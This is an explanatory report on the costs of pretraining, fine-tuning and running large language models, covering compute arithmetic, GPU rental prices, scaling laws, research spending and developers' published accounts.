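# What it costs to train a frontier AI model, to fine-tune one, and to teach one about a single user

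## How a language model is trained, adjusted and run

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce answers, essays or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them in stages that differ enormously in cost. The first stage occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a small adjustment to a finished model can cost a few dollars. Most of the difference comes from the size of the model, the amount of text it processes and the hourly price of using a chip.

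### The stages a model passes through

A model's size is the number of its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mostly of large tables of weights, and the program multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by these weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of one such model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and represents each position in the text as a list of 8,192 numbers. In each layer, the attention part, where the model relates each position to the positions before it, has about 151 million weights. The feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, has about 705 million. The 80 layers have 68.5 billion weights in total, and the tables that turn text into numbers and back add 2.1 billion, hence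 the "70B" in the name.

Text enters the model as tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. The ratio depends on the vocabulary. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

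Before training, a model's weights are random, so its output is too. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more likely. The program repeats this trillions of times. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, much of it from the web, after removing duplicates and sites with a lot of personal information. Roughly half was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. A pretrained model holds a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it has only continued documents and does not reliably follow instructions.

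Post-training, which covers all the training a developer does between pretraining and release, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens behaviour that scores well. Meta used the simpler methods in 2024, saying that reinforcement learning tended to be less stable and harder to scale. Developers have since adopted more complex methods. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly small open model that went through six stages: pretraining, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek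 trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to reproduce what all of them do.

Anyone with access to the finished model can train it further. "Fine-tuning", used on its own, means further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts, such as a firm's support tickets or one person's letters. It can change all the model's weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

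Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and it does not change the weights. Any information the model uses about a particular user must therefore be either in the weights, from earlier training, or in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. Llama 3 was mostly pretrained with a window of about 8,000 tokens, and a later stage raised this to 128,000. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens.

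### Two operations to read, six to train

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For each token, the program multiplies nearly every weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A forward pass, which takes a token through all the layers from first to last, therefore requires about 2 FLOP per parameter, a rule that Kaplan and colleagues set down. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token.

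Training starts with the same forward pass and then adds a backward pass. The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, which yields an error, and works its way down from the top layer. The research group Epoch AI derives the cost of this layer by layer. One matrix multiplication finds how the error would change with each weight in the layer, and so which way to shift that weight. Another finds how the error would change with each number that came up from the layer below (its activations), because the calculation for that lower layer starts from there. Both multiplications are as large as the one in the forward pass, so each costs 2 FLOP per weight. The total is 6, and the research group EleutherAI puts the rule in one line:

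training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule is approximate. The lowest layer has nothing beneath it, so it skips one of the two backward multiplications. Shifting the weights also takes some arithmetic, about 18 FLOP per weight with Adam, a common method, according to Epoch AI. But the program does this once per batch of text, not once per token. Meta's batches for its largest Llama 3 model held 16 million tokens, so the shift added 18 operations per weight to some 96 million. Even if a batch were a single 1,000-token conversation, the shift would add only 18 operations per weight to 6,000. When Epoch AI measured real networks, the backward pass took between one and three times as much computation as the forward pass, and close to twice as much in deep networks with large batches. Its measuring software miscounted some operations, but the result agrees with the derivation.

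Long texts are a more serious exception. Attention compares each token with those before it, and this work grows with the length of the text while the number of weights stays the same. With the formula of Kaplan and colleagues and the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, attention adds about 8% to the arithmetic of the forward pass for a text of 8,000 tokens and more than doubles it at 128,000. Newer designs reduce this work. With a million tokens in the window, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor. The plain rule is good enough for texts of a few thousand tokens, which is the length of most conversations.

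Training on a text once takes about three times the arithmetic of reading it once. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio to compare what developers spend on training models and on running them. A company that can afford to have its model read a user's messages can very nearly afford the arithmetic for one round of training on them, so if training on individual users is impractical, it must be for another reason.

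### Models that use only some of their weights

Many of the largest models, unlike those described so far, use only some of their weights for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts, the experts, instead of one, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an early example, Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. About 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active for any one token.

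The 2-FLOP and 6-FLOP rules count only the active parameters, but all the parameters occupy memory because the next token may need any expert. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion. The *Kimi K3* model card, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, with 16 of 896 experts used for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as the largest model with downloadable weights up to the summer of 2026.

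### From arithmetic to dollars

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the GPU-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. The calculations here use NVIDIA's H100, which the company advertises at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips weights equal to zero and that ordinary training does not use. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (NVIDIA, 2024).

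No real job keeps a chip at its peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and the share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilization. Meta reached 43% with about 8,000 H100s on its largest Llama 3 model, 41% with 16,000, and 38% when it trained on very long texts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume less, 15 to 35%, for pretraining on the H800, a version of the chip with slower connections. Their formula turns operations into money:

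cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A published case gives some support to this reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that full training of a model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. By the 6-FLOP rule, each chip sustained about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a third of its peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million GPU-hours for the same model, some 10% too few. Its dollar estimate is much further off, at $2.9 million against DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper chips. GPU-hours are the steadier unit because dollar figures for training also depend on the assumed rental price.

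### The example model

The calculations that follow all use the same model so that their costs are easier to compare. It has 70 billion parameters, all active, and the layer sizes of Llama 3 70B.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion, all active |
| Layers and width | 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per position |
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion tokens |
| Chip | H100, peak 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second |
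| Utilization | 40% |
| Price | $2 per GPU-hour |
| User | 20,000 tokens a day, written and received |
| Reading one token | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Training on one token | 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Reading a million tokens | about $0.20 |
| Training on a million tokens, once | about $0.59 |

Fifteen trillion tokens is more than 200 per parameter, which is a lot for a model of this size. Meta trained its smaller models well past the point where a larger model would have been a better use of the same computing, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a larger one.

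The prices in the last two rows cover only arithmetic and assume that chips run at full efficiency. They leave out data preparation, failed attempts and idle chips. They are also more accurate for reading text than for writing it, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses a chip inefficiently unless it serves many people at once. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it does not fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

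These are round figures for comparison. Denain and Wu use rental prices from $1.50 to $3.00, and in the spring of 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the price of renting an H100. At $3.00 and 15% utilization, every training cost would be four times as high as the table implies. At $1.50 and Meta's best utilization, every training cost would be about 30% lower. Errors of this size matter to a company's budget, but much less to a comparison between costs that differ by a factor of a million.

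Frontier models are larger than the example model. Pretraining the example takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training run in Epoch AI's list of known runs, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 80 times as much. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 23 times as many parameters as the example but activates fewer per token, and Kimi K3 activates only 1.5 times as many. The example is therefore a reasonable stand-in for estimating the computation such models need to process one user's text. It understates the memory they need, which matters most where a company would have to keep a separate copy of the model for every customer.

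The heavy user in the table exchanges about 14,000 words a day with the model, or 7.3 million tokens a year, which is one two-millionth of the pretraining text. This report compares the cost of building a model with the cost of adjusting it for this one person. Developers are building data centres that draw as much power as a city, but it is not obvious which of these two costs the extra chips would help to meet. A low cost of adjustment would also be of little use if a model could not in practice learn from one person, keep what it knew before, and give that person better answers as a result.

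## What one frontier pretraining run costs

The 6-FLOP rule and the cost formula together give the price of a pretraining run. For the example model, the calculation goes like this:

- Compute: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Output of one chip in an hour: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600 = 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Chip time: 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ = 4.4 million GPU-hours
- Cost: 4.4 million × $2 = about $9 million

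In principle, the training run costs the same whether it takes under 12 days on 16,000 H100s or six months on 1,000.

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 350 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million by the same calculation. On 100,000 H100s, it would take almost five months.

At different rents and levels of utilization, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost:

| Utilization | GPU-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
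|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 350 million | $530 million | $700 million | $960 million | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 560 million | $840 million | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 15% | 940 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.6 billion | $3.3 billion |

The two higher prices are from October 2026, when an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are for renting on demand, whereas a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips for months negotiates a contract. One-year contracts cost less, but their price rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The example's $2 is therefore somewhat low for late 2026. At $2.74, the model would cost $12 million.

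DeepSeek published the chip time for each stage of training DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get its figure of $5.6 million.

DeepSeek also stated that the $5.6 million excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The sum doesn't include salaries or the purchase of the 2,048 chips either. It is comparable with the $9 million for the example model, but not with a company's annual budget.

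### Rent, depreciation or purchase

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so an outsider has to decide what an hour of their use costs. The most thorough attempt is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Their preferred method charges a training run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, and adds the electricity. They assume that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives approximately:

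hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose that a new H100, with its share of the server and the network, costs a round $40,000. It then loses about $1.47 an hour. For electricity, Epoch AI starts from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, takes three quarters of that as the average in training, and multiplies it by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The result is 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or 13 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The example model would then cost about $7 million, of which electricity is less than a tenth.

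Pricing the run at cloud rates is simpler because the rental price already includes power, networking and the cloud provider's profit. This method tends to overstate the cost for a developer that owns its hardware.

Buying the whole cluster costs much more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the run cost $40 million in depreciation and energy. The purchase price depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. For the example model, 16,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost $640 million, while 1,000 chips would cost $40 million but take longer. A company needs this capital before it can start, but the hardware keeps most of its value for the next job.

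The depreciation formula assumes that chips steadily lose value, but the rent of an H100, a chip from 2022, rose over the winter of 2025 to 2026. Anyone who owned H100s in those months probably lost less than the formula assumes. For models up to 2023, cloud prices gave figures about twice as high on average as depreciation did, but for Grok 4 Epoch AI gets $490 million with both methods. One likely reason is that Epoch AI used a rent of $1.90 to $2.20, close to what large customers paid, whereas the older estimates used the public prices of the big cloud companies.

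Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, from early experiments through the final training run. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of that cost with company shares counted as pay, and 19 to 33% without them. Energy accounted for only 2 to 6%.

### How the largest bills have grown

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) applies the depreciation method to 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. It finds that the cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Estimates based on cloud prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold a year. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

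The record since then is patchy, because developers seldom publish what a run cost. Most of the figures below are outside estimates.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Cost of the final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | Inferred |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | Chip time disclosed, rent assumed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Under 10²⁶ | A few tens of millions of dollars | Disclosed |
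| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | $130 million to $1.2 billion | Inferred |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | Inferred |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | No published estimate | Compute inferred |

Anthropic gave the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the business professor Ethan Mollick after he had written about the model, and Willison (2025) reproduced the statement. The figure suggests that not every leading model of that period cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024.

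Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The low end of the range in the table combines the lowest values of all three inputs, and the high end combines the highest, so the true cost is probably well inside the range. Middle values give $400 to $500 million.

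The estimate for Grok 4 has a narrower stated range, but Epoch AI based it on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague". It starts from 246 million H100-hours. If the run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, utilization would be 57%, far above the 38 to 43% that Meta reported. Either xAI used a shorter number format, in which chips run faster, or the estimate of hours or FLOP is off. At 40% utilization, the cost would be the $700 million calculated above.

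At 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data republishes. That much compute would cost $1.3 billion on the example model's assumptions, or $1.8 billion at October 2026 rental prices. OpenAI presumably used newer chips, though, which do about twice as much work per dollar as those of early 2024, so the cost may have been well under $1 billion. Even the estimates that Epoch AI marks "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the "speculative" ones by a factor of 31, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. The figures also cover all the training of a released model, so for recent models they include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run than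 GPT-6 Astra's may well exist.

Estimates of the growth rate now differ too. Epoch AI's page listing costs model by model, where Grok 4 is the latest entry, still gives 2.4-fold a year, while its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5-fold. The higher rate fits other figures in *Trends in AI*. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, a cost growing 2.4-fold a year would reach about $860 million in September 2026, and one growing 3.5-fold would reach $3.2 billion. The available information about GPT-6 Astra fits the lower rate better, but one model with uncertain figures is not enough to decide between the two rates.

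### Why developers pay

Developers accept such bills because they can estimate beforehand how well the model will predict text. They measure this by the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Such relations are called scaling laws. A developer can fit the curve to small, cheap runs and extend it to predict the loss of the expensive one.

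Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide compute between parameters and data. They described the results with this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The two other terms are the penalties for having too small a model and too little data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and put E at 1.817, A at 482, B at 2,085, α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With their values, the formula predicts the following:

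| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Cost | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $9 million | 1.930 |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 229 billion | 4.6 trillion | $9 million | 1.920 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | $700 million | 1.864 |

A loss of 1.930 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. Spending nearly 80 times as much lowers that number to 6.5, and the floor is about 6.2. Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the one before and removes about a third of the remaining avoidable error. The exact numbers are extrapolations from a formula fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters. The floor also depends on the kind of text.

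Even so small a gain may be worth $700 million, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy to predict. Even a small model can finish a common phrase. Much of the remaining improvement is probably in tokens that depend on a rare fact or a correct step in a calculation, and those tokens determine whether an answer is useful. In practice, larger runs have produced models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and customers will pay more for the best model than for the second best. But scaling laws predict only the loss, not which new abilities a lower loss will bring or what anyone will pay for them.

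The 20 tokens per parameter in the table are the best-known result of the 2022 work by Hoffmann's team. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model, so that with ten times the compute, the model would grow 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold. Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

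The example model is the same size as Chinchilla but trains on nearly 11 times as much text, because the Chinchilla rule doesn't count the cost of running the model after training. According to the table, a model of 229 billion parameters would have had a very slightly lower loss for the same $9 million, but every token it read or wrote would take 3.3 times as much arithmetic. After some 20 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model has saved as much computing as its training consumed. Ten million users who each use 20,000 tokens a day would reach that total in about 100 days. For a popular service, the saving is worth a slightly worse loss, and the more users a developer expects, the more text it should use per parameter. But extra text helps less and less, and the supply of good text is finite.

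### The same ability for less money

The largest runs have become more expensive, but any fixed level of ability has become cheaper. The steepest estimate of the fall in the cost of using models comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). It found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), expresses this as a fall of about 47% every quarter since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a five- to tenfold fall each year.

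*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower decline in more than 21,000 posted prices. The price per token fell by only about 10% a year for the same model and roughly halved each year for models of equal quality. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

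These results differ so much partly because they describe different customers. Roodman and Bye follow a customer who wants a fixed score and switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Many customers instead move to newer models that reason at greater length, and their bills may not fall. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price decline changed by two thirds. The claim that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year is therefore reliable only for customers whose needs stay the same and resemble a benchmark.

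Training has become cheaper in the same sense. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was the stronger model, yet its final run took about a sixth of the compute and cost about a seventh as much. This understates the saving, because the $40 million for GPT-4 is based on depreciation and the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 on rental prices. Some of the saving came from better methods, such as the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek could also start from what other developers had paid to learn about which methods work.

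## What developers spend beyond the final run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the research before the final run. The large developers whose budgets are known spend several times as much on research computing as on final runs. They also pay staff and run the finished models for customers. Research costs the same however many people use the model, which is the main economic reason everyone gets the same model.

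### What research compute buys

Developers cannot tell from theory alone which changes will improve a model, so they run experiments. Researchers think up the ideas and write the code, and chips run the tests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the two as dependent on each other, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and the chips are useful only if researchers come up with experiments worth running.

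An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers repeat promising tests at several sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large also trains on ten times as much text, so it needs 100 times the compute. The table uses the example model's chip, utilization and price. The numbers of tests are invented to show how such a budget adds up.

| Run | Cost of one | Number | Total |
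|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | $170 | 10,000 | $1.7 million |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | $8,300 | 1,000 | $8.3 million |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | $830,000 | 50 | $41 million |
| Final run of the example model | $9 million | 1 | $9 million |

In this budget, the final run is 15% of the total, and the 50 largest tests make up most of the rest. Fifty is a reasonable number, given that Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, though most were much smaller.

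Developers also use research compute to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. If the example model wrote a trillion tokens, the computation would cost about $200,000 at 40% utilization. But generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 10% utilization, the cost would be $800,000. If the developer then kept only the best tenth of the text, a trillion usable tokens would cost $8 million, nearly as much as the final run.

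Developers spend some of the money on models they never release, because a large run may disappoint or a better model may be ready first. Chips also cost money while a job waits for its turn or engineers look for the bug that stopped it.

Greater use of AI in research is unlikely to shrink this bill. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling compute alone speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, but under any formula of this kind, a company whose AI does more of the researchers' work has a reason to buy more chips for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to track how developers allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July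 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### The final run's share

Few developers publish both their research spending and enough about their models to estimate what the final runs cost. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, came close by disclosing their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

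Companies pay to develop a model months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with releases in calendar year 2025. For Z.ai, both periods were a quarter earlier. They then converted each model's training FLOP into dollars.

Utilization, rent and the compute of some models were uncertain, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In each round, they applied the same utilization and rent to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This gives a wider range of results than separate draws would, because errors in different models can't cancel out.

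| Company | Research compute | Share of final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

If these shares held for the example model, its $9 million final run would be part of a research budget of $40 million to $90 million. A $700 million run would be part of a budget of $3 billion to $7 billion.

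The exact percentages are unreliable. A final run costs 4.7 times as much at $3 an hour and 15% utilization as at $1.50 and 35%, and all four values are within the ranges Denain and Wu consider plausible. For reinforcement learning, they give a utilization of 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

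MiniMax's total has a smaller problem. Denain and Wu put its research compute at $141 million for twelve months, but a separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts it at $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the second figure is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower.

The percentages also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs took 10% of the money at 40% utilization and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP. That is still a minority, and Denain and Wu found that final runs took a minority of spending at three companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35. However, three companies are a small sample, and the figures describe 2024 and 2025.

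### Research, customers and staff in company accounts

Research compute is itself only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
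| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. Those for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them "somewhat speculative". Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40%. If Anthropic kept 40% of its $4.5 billion in revenue after paying the direct costs of its service, those costs were $2.7 billion. The estimate assumes that all of that money went on computing.

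Better figures for Anthropic became available on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing showed that these costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year.

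Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter and 58% in the third. The second-quarter figure and the half-year totals imply about 72% for the first quarter, so the ratio fell before it rose. Higher prices account for part of the rise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which the amended filing describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. These interim accounts are unaudited.

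The total is a reported expense, but its division between research and customers is partly an estimate and involves judgement, because a company can move the same chips between training and serving. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the first-half bill went to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. That share is under $3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was more than five times as much. Serving customers was profitable by that measure, and research computing, at roughly $6 billion, used a little under half of the revenue left after paying for customers' computing.

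If the same split held in the third quarter, serving customers would have cost less than $3.3 billion. This estimate may be too low because revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third.

Staff now account for a much smaller share of spending than in the older estimates, which put them at between a fifth and a half of a model's development cost. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay. That was about a tenth of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This share is not strictly comparable with the older estimates, because operating expenses also include the cost of serving customers and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

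Less is known about OpenAI. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. They list revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, according to Epoch AI. That would put its 2025 compute spending at about $17 billion, close to what it paid Microsoft.

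Neither figure separates spending on research from spending on serving customers. But the final run would be under 4% of OpenAI's compute spending for the year even at $1.8 billion, the highest estimate given earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

### A fixed cost shared by all users

Development is a fixed cost: a developer pays it once, however many people then use the model. Inference is a marginal cost, which grows with every request. For one year of use:

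cost per user = development cost ÷ number of users + inference cost per user

This comparison assumes that research and the final run together cost $90 million for the example model, with a ratio of research to final-run spending like OpenAI's in 2024, and $7 billion for a frontier model on the same basis. The arithmetic for the heavy user's 7.3 million tokens a year costs about $1.50 on the example model.

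| Users | Development per user, example model | Development per user, frontier model | Inference per user | Inference for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $90 | $7,000 | $1.50 | $1.5 million |
| 100 million | $0.90 | $70 | $1.50 | $150 million |
| 1 billion | $0.09 | $7 | $1.50 | $1.5 billion |

Developing the frontier model costs less than 60 cents a month per user if a billion people share the cost, but more than almost anyone could afford if only a million do. For the example model, a year of inference costs as much as all of development at about 60 million users, and more with a larger number of users.

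The inference figure is a lower bound because it is based on 40% utilization, which is high for generating text, and leaves out any long reasoning a model generates before it answers. Frontier models may cost many times that much to run.

The table also spreads development over a full year, which is generous. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If a developer had to recover the $7 billion in six months and then spend it again, the yearly charge would double to $140 per user at 100 million users. Some research carries over to the next model, but developers still have to keep paying for new models because their existing ones soon become outdated.

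These costs strongly favour one model for everyone. If a developer divided 100 million users into 100 groups and developed a model like the example from scratch for each group, the cost per user would rise from $0.90 to $90. If it shared the research and repeated only the final run, that run would cost $9 per user instead of 9 cents. Pretraining a separate model for each person would cost $9 million per person.

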